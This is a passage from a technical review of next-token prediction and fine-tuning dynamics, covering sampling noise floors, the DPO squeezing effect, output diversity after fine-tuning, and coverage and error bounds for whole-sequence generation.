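So far the model has trained on the true probabilities. In practice it sees one sampled token at a time, so the k possible logits no longer stay equal. Let v be their variance and η the step size. Late in training, sampling adds to the variance and the gradient pulls the logits back together:

dv/dt = η(k − 1)/k² − 2v/k

The two effects balance at v = η(k − 1)/(2k). A small variance v among the logits adds v/2 to the KL divergence, so training levels off at

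KL ≈ η(k − 1)/(4k)

The floor is zero for a context with only one possible next token, where sampling is not random. The main text of the paper gives the floor as (k − 1)/(4k), but this is its value for a step size of η = 1, and Appendix D shows that the floor is proportional to η. The derivation also assumes small steps, so the figure of 1/4 for very ambiguous contexts is not a fixed limit on accuracy. The floor varies little among contexts with ten or more possible next tokens, because at k = 10 it is already 90 per cent of its maximum.

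The table compares k = 1 with k = 10 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The KL divergences at different times come from solving the equation for g and leave out sampling noise.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions needed | 2 | 20 |
| Storage per context, relative to k = 1 | 1 | 8.5 to 10 |
| KL divergence at the start | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| KL divergence at t = 10 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| KL divergence at t = 100 | 0.012 | 0.51 |
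| KL divergence at t = 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Time t to reach a KL divergence of 0.1 | 22 | 198 |
| Noise floor at a step size of 0.1 | 0 | 0.023 |

A smaller step size lowers the floor but slows learning. Suppose a context with k = 10 occurs 10,000 times. With a step size of 0.1, t reaches 1,000 and the KL divergence ends at about 0.011 + 0.023 = 0.034. With a step size of 0.01, t reaches only 100 and the KL divergence is still above 0.5. Developers usually begin with large steps and shrink them during training, which gets most of the benefit of both fast learning and a low floor.

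Zucchet and colleagues checked these results on a linear classifier with 256 dimensions and 256 tokens, trained simultaneously on contexts with six different values of k. When the classifier could store all the contexts, the ambiguous ones had higher loss, and all losses eventually fell at about the predicted pace. When there were too many to store, the loss on ambiguous contexts stayed high while the model still learned the others. The extra loss from sampling also grew with k. The experiment does not test the height of the floor, because training on many contexts changes the effective step size for each.

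### A transformer trained on word triples

The transformer experiments use the text that Zucchet and colleagues generated from word triples in children's stories, and the true distributions for this text are known. The vocabulary has 2,000 words, and the contexts are about 1.1 million different word pairs. The standard model has four layers and 4 million weights.

Among pairs that appeared equally often, the KL divergence rose with the effective support size. The model consistently gave too much probability to words that never follow the pair, which made its text more random than the original. This agrees with the theorem about the best imperfect fit and with the gradual decline of impossible tokens during training. In models that train on each other's output, this error would broaden the distribution, whereas sampling noise narrows it.

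When generating text, developers often discard tokens below some probability threshold, which removes much of the leaked probability. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) justifies this practice by assuming a limit on the errors in the log-probabilities, so that any token above the threshold must really be possible. But if a bad token has a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token and keep the good one. The paper proposes using W to work out which tokens might have probability only because of the softmax bottleneck.

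To find out what causes the errors, Zucchet and colleagues changed one thing at a time. For each version of the model, they estimated how often a context with a given effective support size must occur for the model to reach a KL divergence of 0.5. They could then see whether a change helped all contexts equally or helped the ambiguous ones more.

| Change | Prediction of the linear model | Result |
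|---|---|---|
| More training steps (356 to 12,000) | Ambiguous contexts much slower early on, equal relative progress later | Helped all contexts alike, with no sign of the early phase |
| A wider transformer with the same last layer | Room for more contexts of every kind | Helped all contexts alike, with little further gain for the largest models |
| More dimensions in the last layer only | Helps ambiguous contexts most | As predicted |
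| Training on true probabilities, not sampled words | Helps only ambiguous contexts | As predicted |

The early phase may have ended before the shortest run did, as Zucchet and colleagues presume. This is plausible, since 356 steps already cover nearly 12 million words, but it leaves the formula for early learning untested on transformers.

The result for dimensions has two possible explanations, which the experiment cannot separate. Narrowing the last layer limits both the distributions it can represent and the signal that the rest of the network receives. The experiment also covers only a small range of informative widths, because the transformer itself has 256 dimensions and widening the last layer to 512 or 1,024 adds no real capacity.

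Training on true probabilities removes the noise floor and gives the model far more information at each step, because it provides the whole distribution instead of a single word. The extra information is probably the larger benefit for contexts that occur only a few times. These runs gradually reduced the step size, which should have removed most of the noise floor anyway.

All four comparisons test only the direction of an effect, not whether a transformer's capacity falls as 1/k or whether the threshold is at 2k dimensions.

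### OLMo-2 against a larger OLMo-2

The true next-token distribution of natural text is unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues used the predictions of OLMo-2 13B, an open language model with 13 billion weights, in its place. They ran this model and the smaller OLMo-2 1B on 100,000 passages of 512 tokens from the models' training text, and measured how far the smaller model's predictions were from the larger model's. They calculated the effective support size of each context from the larger model's prediction.

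They estimated frequency by counting how many other contexts had similar context vectors in the larger model. On the word triples, where the true frequencies are known, the estimate's rank correlation with them was 0.92 when every position in the text counted equally, but only 0.24 when every distinct context counted once. The method therefore works for common contexts but is unreliable for rare ones.

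Among contexts with similar estimated frequencies, the two models disagreed more where the larger one spread its probability over more tokens. Within a frequency band, effective support size explained up to 37 per cent of the variation in the KL divergence (both on a logarithmic scale). The relationship was weakest at intermediate frequencies. OLMo-2 7B was closer to the 13B model overall, but it improved most on common contexts with few likely next tokens. In the experiment with word triples, by contrast, extra dimensions helped ambiguous contexts most. Zucchet and colleagues suggest explanations for this difference but have not tested them.

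Using a larger model as the ground truth is a serious weakness. If the curse of ambiguity is real, the 13B model also makes its largest errors on ambiguous contexts, so part of the measured gap may come from those errors. The comparison also misses any errors that the two models share.

The measure of ambiguity has a similar problem. The larger model may spread its probability because many tokens can follow, or because it can't predict which one will. In the second case, a difficult calculation with one correct answer would look ambiguous, and the smaller model's predictions would probably differ from the larger one's there too. Difficulty alone could therefore produce some of the correlation. The result is consistent with the curse of ambiguity, but the word triples are much better evidence for it.

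The two models also agreed closely on a group of apparently rare contexts. In the examples that Zucchet and colleagues inspected, the last few tokens had appeared earlier in the passage, followed by the same continuation. One was a list of country statistics that repeated the phrase "Infant mortality rate" for each country. In this group, the previous token followed by the correct next one had occurred earlier in the passage 61 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent elsewhere. The models could therefore copy the next token from the passage without having learned that context in training.

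## Pushing probabilities down during fine-tuning

Ordinary next-token training raises the probability of the token that came next, and other tokens lose probability only because the total must stay at one. Fine-tuning often adds steps that directly lower the probability of some tokens.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary next-token training on example answers to prompts. Many then train on preferences. For each prompt they have a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, which people or another model have compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from such pairs with the loss

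−log σ(βm), with m = log [p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)] − log [p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻)]

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), p_ref is the model before DPO, and β is a constant. The margin m is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two answers. Differentiating the loss shows that a DPO step is an ordinary step on the preferred answer plus a reversed step on the rejected one. Both steps have weight β(1 − σ(βm)), which shrinks as the margin grows.

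The loss depends only on the margin, so it also falls if both answers become less likely and the rejected one drops further. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) report this happening in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgements of chatbot answers. On average, the log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.4, but that of preferred answers also fell by 11.9, which makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. The probability that both answers lost must have gone to other outputs.

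### How one step changes other predictions

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, look for the missing probability by following a single training step. A step of size η on context i changes the log-probabilities in another context j by

Δ log p(· | j) ≈ −η Aⱼ Kⱼᵢ Gᵢ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Gᵢ is the prediction gap p − y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of context i. Kⱼᵢ measures how similar the two contexts are to the model, and turns this gap into changes in the logits of context j. In the linear softmax classifier with fixed context vectors, it is just the number hⱼ · hᵢ. In a full network it is a V × V matrix, and each entry is the dot product of two logits' gradients with respect to all the weights. Aⱼ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting their weighted average:

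Δ log pₖ = Δzₖ − Σₘ pₘ Δzₘ

In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls the three factors normalisation (A), similarity (K) and prediction gap (G). For an answer with many tokens, each position counts as a separate context, made up of the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, and the effects of all positions add up.

Ren and Sutherland first tested this account on supervised fine-tuning. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or from UltraFeedback, a set of answers by various language models. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked 14 kinds of answer, including rephrasings, answers to other prompts and shuffled words.

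Rephrasings of the correct answer became more likely at first and then less likely, while shuffled words became less likely throughout. The formula explains both. Training on one answer raises the probability of similar ones while the prediction gap is large, but this effect weakens as the gap closes, and the correct answer's rising probability continues to leave less for all others. Answers to other training prompts kept gaining probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could make a model answer one question with facts from another. This is plausible, but they tracked probabilities and did not count such mistakes.

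The formula leaves out terms of order η², so it is accurate only for small steps. To apply it over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative similarities between examples stay fairly stable. They computed K directly for a small network trained on handwritten digits. The size of K changed a lot, but after the early epochs the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed much the same. This calculation takes too much computation for language models, so they estimated a lower bound on K from the observed changes in the predictions. That check is partly circular, because K is meant to explain those same changes. The formula therefore predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

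### The squeezing effect

Suppose a step pushes down token r, and let ε be the step size times h · h. The reversed gradient changes the logits of that context by ε(p − y), where y is 1 for token r and 0 for all others. The logit of r falls by ε(1 − p_r), and every other logit rises by ε times that token's probability, so the logits of the most likely other tokens rise the most. Ordinary training instead lowers the logits of the most likely wrong tokens the most.

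If tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, a step that pushes down D with ε = 1 changes their logits by +0.60, +0.30, +0.08 and −0.98. Softmax then gives probabilities of 0.687, 0.254, 0.054 and 0.005. A gains 0.087, but only 0.015 of that comes from D. The rest comes from B and C, which the step did not target. After five such steps, A's probability is 0.97, and B's has fallen from 0.30 to 0.025.

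Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that token r always loses probability and that the likeliest of the other tokens always gains, whatever the step size. For small steps, putting the logit changes into the normalisation formula shows what happens to every other token k:

Δ log pₖ ≈ ε (pₖ + p_r − S)

S is the sum of squared probabilities, used as the measure of narrowness in the calculations on model collapse. A token other than r gains only if its probability is above S − p_r. In the example this threshold is 0.457 − 0.02 = 0.437, so only A gains. If all tokens are equally likely, the threshold is zero and all the others gain equally. The table shows the result of one step of size 1 on each of the four tokens.

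| Token pushed down | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| A | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.810 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.705 | 0.261 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| D | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.005 |

Pushing down the favourite spreads its probability over all the other tokens. Pushing down a rare token takes the most probability from the tokens between it and the favourite, as Ren and Sutherland say. They also say that the favourite gains more when the rejected token is rarer, but for a given set of probabilities the formula implies that it gains more when the rejected token is more probable. In the table, A gains most when the step pushes down B.

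This is Ren and Sutherland's explanation for why DPO tends to work better on answers sampled from the current model. In a fixed dataset, people or other models wrote the answers, so the rejected ones contain many tokens that the current model considers very unlikely. The model's own samples consist mostly of likely tokens. The formula supports this argument. If r is drawn at random from the model's own distribution, the average of p_r is S, and the expected first-order change in every token's log-probability is zero, counting the draws in which that token is r. The pushes then cancel on average instead of building up in favour of one token.

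In principle, DPO limits the damage by reducing the weight of pairs it has already separated. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that this reduction is often too weak for rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. The damage also occurs outside DPO. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the effect for a form of reinforcement learning, where penalising a sampled token raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities.

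### Language models after DPO

When Ren and Sutherland trained their language models with DPO, almost all the answers they tracked lost probability. Rephrasings of rejected answers lost it faster than rephrasings of preferred ones, which fits the similarity factor, since neither kind was in the training data. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred answers. The sum of these log-probabilities over an answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which makes predictions more peaked, made the other answers lose probability faster.

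These results fit the squeezing effect well. But the measurement uses the text of the preferred answer, not text the model generates. It therefore shows that next-token predictions became sharper, but not which complete answers became more likely. The most likely token at each position doesn't have to belong to a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suspect that sharper predictions are why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

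Their remedy is to include the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning. This makes those answers likely before DPO begins, so DPO no longer pushes down tokens that are already unlikely. They tried this on the Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then compared its answers to about 1,000 test questions with those of a model trained in the usual way.

| Passes of DPO | Wins according to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wins according to Claude 3 Haiku |
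|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two judges' results differ by up to 14 percentage points, and a result of 52 per cent on 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance.

Mouiche and Bahi tested the same remedy and several other methods on Pythia-410M. IPO uses a fixed target margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO adds a target for the change in each answer's probability. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on a rejected answer once its tokens have become unlikely. The table gives average changes in log-probability during preference training.

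| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| DPO after training on rejected answers too | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy protected unrelated answers somewhat but did not stop the preferred ones from becoming less likely. This doesn't contradict the win rates, which come from a larger model and measure the quality of answers, not their probability. Gate-DPO's success supports the idea that pushing down unlikely answers causes the damage. However, Cal-DPO did nearly as well without taking into account how unlikely the rejected answers were, so limiting how far the probabilities can move may matter just as much.

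### When the two answers are similar

The four-token example leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer. At the first position where the two answers differ, they have the same context, and the two pushes add up to

ε(y_c − p) + ε(p − y_r) = ε(y_c − y_r)

where c is the preferred token and y_c and y_r mark the two tokens with a 1. The probabilities cancel, so only the two logits change and there is no squeezing. If B is preferred to D in the example, B rises from 0.30 to 0.54 and A falls to 0.40. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and apply their analysis to the later positions, where the contexts differ. There, the pushes on the rejected answer affect the preferred one only to the extent that the contexts are similar.

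With fixed context vectors, then, training a model to prefer one single-token answer over another can never lower the preferred answer's probability. But in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that this probability can fall in language models. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights on a single prompt with one-word answers. The preferred word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". In other cases the opposite answer gained probability, and training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

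To explain this, Razin and colleagues let the context vector h change as well. A training step then adds η(w_c − w_r) to h, where w_c and w_r are the rows of W for the chosen and rejected words, and the logit of any word k changes by η wₖ · (w_c − w_r). Suppose the words differ mainly in one dimension, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h by +η in this dimension, which changes the three logits by +2η, −2η and −3η. This raises "No" relative to "Never" by η, as intended, but raises "Yes" relative to "No" by 4η. The update to W still favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

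For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. They added up the context vectors along each answer, took the dot product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Earlier work had attributed the fall to answers with nearly the same wording, but the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it. Pairs with high scores often had long rejected answers, which makes sense because each extra token adds another downward push.

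The last experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that the effect can be harmful. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers in which both were usually refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to compliant answers. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented this. So it is not always safe to push down the probability of answers sampled from the model itself, although they sampled these answers only once, before training, and did not resample as the model changed.

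*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises another explanation, that the fall is inevitable, but the argument applies only to answers drawn at random from the reference model. For those answers, the expected value of log(p/p_ref) is minus a KL divergence, so their average log-probability must fall as soon as the model changes. Preferred answers are chosen as the better of two, and their log-probability could rise while that of the rejected answers falls further, as happened with Gate-DPO.

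Similarity better explains why preferred answers become less likely, because it accounts for the one-word cases and predicts which pairs cause the largest drops. The squeezing effect better explains why unrelated answers become less likely and the most likely tokens gain probability. Ren and Sutherland consider the two explanations compatible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in the same training run.

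### Does supervised fine-tuning also narrow the output?

Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answers, so the squeezing effect does not apply to it. Yet many researchers have found that fine-tuned models give answers that vary too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this by dividing the model's S by the true S. The ratio is above 1 when two samples from the model match too often, and below 1 when its answers vary too much.

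For the one-hot model, this ratio follows from the count formula in the model-collapse calculations. With n samples for a context, its expected value is

1 + (N − 1)/n

where N = 1/S is the effective number of possible tokens. A table of counts is therefore always slightly too narrow on average, because squaring turns random errors in either direction into a higher S.

A transformer can also have systematic errors. If bₖ is the average error for token k over many training runs, the expected excess in S is

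variance + Σₖ bₖ² + 2 Σₖ pₖ bₖ

Only the last of the three terms can be negative. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the most likely tokens, and it can outweigh the other two.

Skobelev and colleagues measured these terms in two invented languages in which the next token depends on the previous 16. The first has 1,024 tokens, and its true probabilities come from a linear softmax classifier. They trained small GPT-style models on it from scratch, using 32,000 to 1 million sequences. For the second, which has 50,000 tokens, they first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens and then fine-tuned them on 500 to 1 million sequences. In each language they trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes to separate random from systematic errors.

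In the first language, models trained on the fewest sequences were too varied, much as small transformers gave some probability to impossible words in the experiments on ambiguous contexts. With more data, most became somewhat too narrow. In the second language, two samples from a model matched about 5.2 times as often as they should before fine-tuning, and still about 4.5 times as often after fine-tuning on 500 sequences. The count formula could not have predicted either result. Contexts of 16 tokens almost never repeat, so n has no meaningful value, and Skobelev and colleagues stress that the formula is exact only for tables.

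They also prove that the two values of S differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. A model that predicts well enough must therefore have roughly the right spread. To test whether this helps in practice, they fine-tuned four Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion weights on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the ratios for all four stayed within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. One Qwen model went from 0.99 to 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered.

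A ratio of 1 does not prove that a model assigns the right probabilities to the right answers, but the survey predictions also moved much closer to the human distributions. On programming problems, where the measure was the similarity of code structure, the median ratios of the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning and from 0.92 to 1.00 afterwards.

Fine-tuning "fixes" the problem, as the title claims, only if developers have enough answers from the population they want to imitate. Preference training has a different goal. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the model that best meets this goal may give a narrower range of answers than people do, and more data would not remove that difference.

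## From single tokens to whole sequences

The models so far predict one token from a given context. In training, every context comes from real text, but when a language model generates text, it predicts from contexts that include its own earlier output. An early mistake can therefore lead to a context unlike any in the training text, where another mistake is more likely.

A simple estimate suggests that long texts are unlikely to be free of errors. If each token independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, a text of 1,000 tokens is free of errors with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and one of 10,000 tokens with probability of about 0.00005. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that some researchers have speculated that such compounding errors are a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

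The estimate assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, and that a single wrong token makes the whole text wrong. But a model with the same average error rate could get 10 per cent of the tokens wrong in 1 per cent of texts and none wrong in the rest, leaving 99 per cent of texts free of error. A model may also correct a mistake later in the text. When many continuations are acceptable, there is no single right token, so a theory has to compare probabilities of whole texts.

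### A linear softmax classifier at every step

The autoregressive linear model extends the linear softmax classifier to whole texts. A fixed function φ turns the text so far and a candidate next token k into a list of m numbers, called features. A single list of weights θ, the same at every position, turns the features into logits:

zₖ = θ · φ(text so far, k)

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After each new token, φ recomputes the features, which can depend on the entire text so far, for example on whether a bracket is still open. The earlier classifier z = Wh is the special case where φ places the context vector h in a block reserved for token k, so θ is W written as one long list. As with fixed context vectors, the loss is convex.

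Rohatgi and colleagues measure a model's error on whole texts by the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√P − √Q)²

where P is a text's true probability, Q is the model's, and the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and 2 if they have no text in common. If someone grades texts on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average grade is at most D below that of real texts.

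Suppose that one of M candidate models is exactly right, and that training picks the one that gives n independent texts the highest probability. For a wrong model, the average of √(Q/P) over real texts is Σ √(PQ) = 1 − D²/2. Multiplied over n texts, this ratio averages at most e^(−nD²/2). The wrong model can win only if the product is at least 1, so the probability of this is also at most e^(−nD²/2). Adding up these probabilities for all M models shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model has

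D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n

Foster, Block and Misra proved this bound in 2024, and it does not depend on the length of the texts. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.01, D is at most 0.048, whether the texts have ten tokens or a million. A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each text counts as one sample. Longer texts also provide more tokens to learn from, and because the same weights apply at every position, the error per token can shrink as the length grows. For the autoregressive linear model, which has infinitely many candidates, D² is at most about m/n, up to logarithmic factors.

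### When no candidate is right

This guarantee fails if every candidate is wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. An example adapted from Rohatgi and colleagues shows why. Each prompt has one correct answer of 100 tokens, and training selects one of two models. Model A answers every prompt correctly except for 0.1 per cent, where it gives each correct token a probability of one half. Model B answers those prompts correctly, but on another 7 per cent it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

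Model A gives a wrong answer to 0.1 per cent of prompts and model B to 1.4 per cent. But next-token training favours B, because A's average loss per text is 0.001 × 100 × log 2 ≈ 0.069 and B's is only 0.07 × log(5/4) ≈ 0.016. The loss counts all 100 uncertain tokens in each of A's bad answers, although one wrong token is enough to make an answer wrong. Training would still favour B if B had trouble with up to 31 per cent of prompts instead of 7, and this limit rises in proportion to the length of the answers.

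In general, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the squared error of next-token training is at most about L(b + log V) times that of the best model in the class, plus a term that vanishes with more data. Here L is the length of the texts and b is the largest logit allowed. The bound requires a small addition to training, in which several models are trained on separate parts of the data and the best one is kept.

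They also prove that a factor proportional to L is unavoidable in the worst case for any loss that adds up token by token. The result is limited because the proof uses models with separate weights for each position, and the best of these models has a squared error of only 2^(−L), so even L times that error is tiny.

A method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, avoids the growth with length. It compares two models by giving each training text the score

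τ(r) = (√(1/r) − 1) / (√(1/r) + 1)

where r is the first model's probability for the whole text divided by the second's. A positive score counts against the first model. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so a single text has limited influence however long it is. Comparing A with B gives a score of almost 1 on the rare 0.1 per cent of prompts and −0.056 on the 7 per cent. The average is about −0.003, so the better model, A, wins.

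The ρ-estimator, however, is impractical for a model with many weights, because it has to compare each candidate with every other. Rohatgi and colleagues show, under an assumption also used in cryptography, that no fast algorithm for autoregressive linear models can reduce the factor L to something that grows more slowly than every power of L. This does not rule out a factor of √L. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can find a hidden subset of bits from noisy reports of whether its sum is odd or even. With a vocabulary of two tokens, predicting blocks of K tokens at once reduces the factor to L/K, but the computation grows steeply with K.

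These bounds may not matter much for real language models. Suppose the tokens are independent and a model's overlap with the truth, Σ √(PQ), is 0.99 for each token. Over 1,000 tokens the overlap falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, so D² is almost 2, its maximum. Multiplying the best model's error by L then gives a bound above this maximum, which is useless because every model satisfies it. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for training on large text collections.

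### Whether sampling can find a good answer

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if the right answer turns up among many samples. In best-of-N sampling, developers draw N answers and keep the best one according to some check, such as running a program. Reinforcement learning also depends on good answers turning up, because it can reward only the answers that a model produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when next-token training leaves enough probability on good answers. (Four of them also worked on the paper by Rohatgi and colleagues.)

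Their measure is the probability that a true answer y to a prompt x has at most 1/N of its true probability in the model:

Cov_N = P[ p_true(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

Chen and colleagues call this the coverage profile, but "uncovered share" is a clearer name because lower values are better. If a correct answer has a true probability of 10 per cent and the model gives it at least a twentieth of that, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that 1,000 samples will include it. They prove that a low uncovered share is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. The exact conditions for reinforcement learning are still unknown.

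The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. Suppose a model is perfect on 99 per cent of prompts and gives each correct token a probability of one half on the rest. With answers of 100 tokens, the KL divergence is 0.01 × 100 × log 2 ≈ 0.69, and with 1,000 tokens it is 6.9. The uncovered share is 1 per cent in both cases, for any number of samples that anyone could afford. A low KL divergence does guarantee good coverage, because

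Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

but for answers of 1,000 tokens this formula would need N above 10³⁰ to promise an uncovered share of 10 per cent.

Such cases are hard to avoid, because if one text in n is of a particular kind, a sample of n texts can easily miss that kind, just as it can miss a rare token. The model's predictions for those texts are then based on a guess, and a wrong guess can add to the loss at every token. Chen and colleagues prove that even with a single feature, the KL divergence of any method that outputs an autoregressive linear model can be at least L/(4n) with a probability of at least 25 per cent, although the missing texts make up only about 1/n of the total.

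The main theorem shows that, for models with m features, the uncovered share is at most about m/n times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the length. The proof compares the trained model with the true distribution. A model that fails to cover some share of the true answers also fails to cover about that share of the training answers, and each uncovered training answer lowers the model's total log-probability by at least log N relative to the true distribution. On the remaining answers, a wrong model can beat the true distribution only slightly, by luck. A model with poor coverage therefore gives the training text a lower probability than the true distribution does, so training would not choose it. The bound barely depends on length because the proof doesn't depend on how badly the model does on the uncovered answers.

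The bound m/n is useless if there are more features than texts. A second theorem replaces m with how much the next token's features vary given the earlier text, summed over all positions. A token that the earlier text determines adds nothing to this sum, so the bound can stay low for long texts with few real choices, but it grows with length if every token is a choice.

These theorems assume that the true model is among the candidates. Chen and colleagues relax this assumption for classes in which the average of any two models is also a candidate. Most classes of linear softmax models don't meet this condition, because averaging softmax distributions can produce a distribution outside the class. Yang and colleagues used such averages to get around the softmax bottleneck.

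The theorems also assume that training finds the best fit. With stochastic gradient descent that uses each text once, length can matter again, because one step size has to work for all prompts. On some prompts, the gradients from a text's L tokens add up, so only very small steps are safe. But on prompts where the gradient stays small however long the text is, training with such small steps takes a number of texts proportional to L. Dividing each batch's gradient by the gradient's norm removes the dependence on length. Chen and colleagues suspect that Adam has a similar benefit but have not proved it.

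### Finding paths through a graph

To test the difference between coverage and KL divergence, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph has 8, 16 or 24 layers of four nodes, and many of the nodes are dead ends. In 94 per cent of the training examples, only one path leads to the target. In 5 per cent, half of the layers offer two usable nodes, and the correct choice depends on whether the sum of all usable nodes in the graph is odd or even. In the last 1 per cent, any of 16 paths is acceptable.

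After training on 512,000 examples, the KL divergence was roughly proportional to the number of layers, while the uncovered share did not depend on it. The theory predicts this result, but the experiment's design makes it almost inevitable. The transformers failed to learn the difficult rule, and a model that guesses must make 4, 8 or 12 two-way choices. Its KL divergence on the examples that use this rule is proportional to the number of choices, but these examples always make up 5 per cent of the data. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism can occur in transformers, but not that it is common in natural text.

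Another experiment showed that coverage can get worse while the KL divergence improves. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on two kinds of graph with opposite rules for choosing the path. One kind made up 90 per cent of the data and the other 10 per cent, and the model could not tell the two kinds apart. A simple calculation shows what to expect from a model that always splits its probability between the two rules in the same way.

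| Probability of the common and the rare rule | KL divergence | Correct path in 1 sample | In 5 samples | In 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 94.1% | 96.5% |

The 90–10 split has the lowest KL divergence possible for such a model and is better when the model gets only one attempt, but the even split is better with five or more. In the experiment, the KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, whereas the uncovered share fell and then rose, so the best version for repeated sampling came from the middle of the run. To find such versions without knowing the true probabilities, Chen and colleagues compared saved versions of the model in pairs and counted how often one gave a held-out answer at least N times the probability that the other did. Choosing the version with the smallest worst-case count gave better results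 than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

### Tokens that depend on one another

So far, each text has counted as one independent sample, which ignores how much a model can learn from the individual tokens. Neighbouring tokens depend on one another and appear in overlapping contexts, so 1,000 tokens of one text are worth less than 1,000 independent examples. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, take this into account. Their texts are still independent, but each token depends on the previous c tokens, and the model uses the same c tokens as context. They prove that the test loss exceeds the training loss on average by at most

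(2b(1 + 2c) + log V) √(τI / (2nL))

for n texts of L tokens. I is the amount of information that the weights contain about the training text, in units of 1.44 bits. The quantity τ is 4 for independent tokens and larger the longer the text's past continues to affect it. The factor 1 + 2c arises because changing one token affects its own prediction and the context of up to c later ones.

Kavian and colleagues can remove this factor by measuring τ for blocks of c tokens instead of single tokens. But consecutive blocks overlap, so the new τ is at least 4c. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, contexts of 128 tokens and logits between −10 and 10, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 then requires at least 21 million training tokens per unit of information. If the weights contain one megabyte of information about the training text, the guarantee requires more than 100 trillion tokens. So the bound shows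 which factors can widen the gap, but it is far too loose to predict the gap's size.

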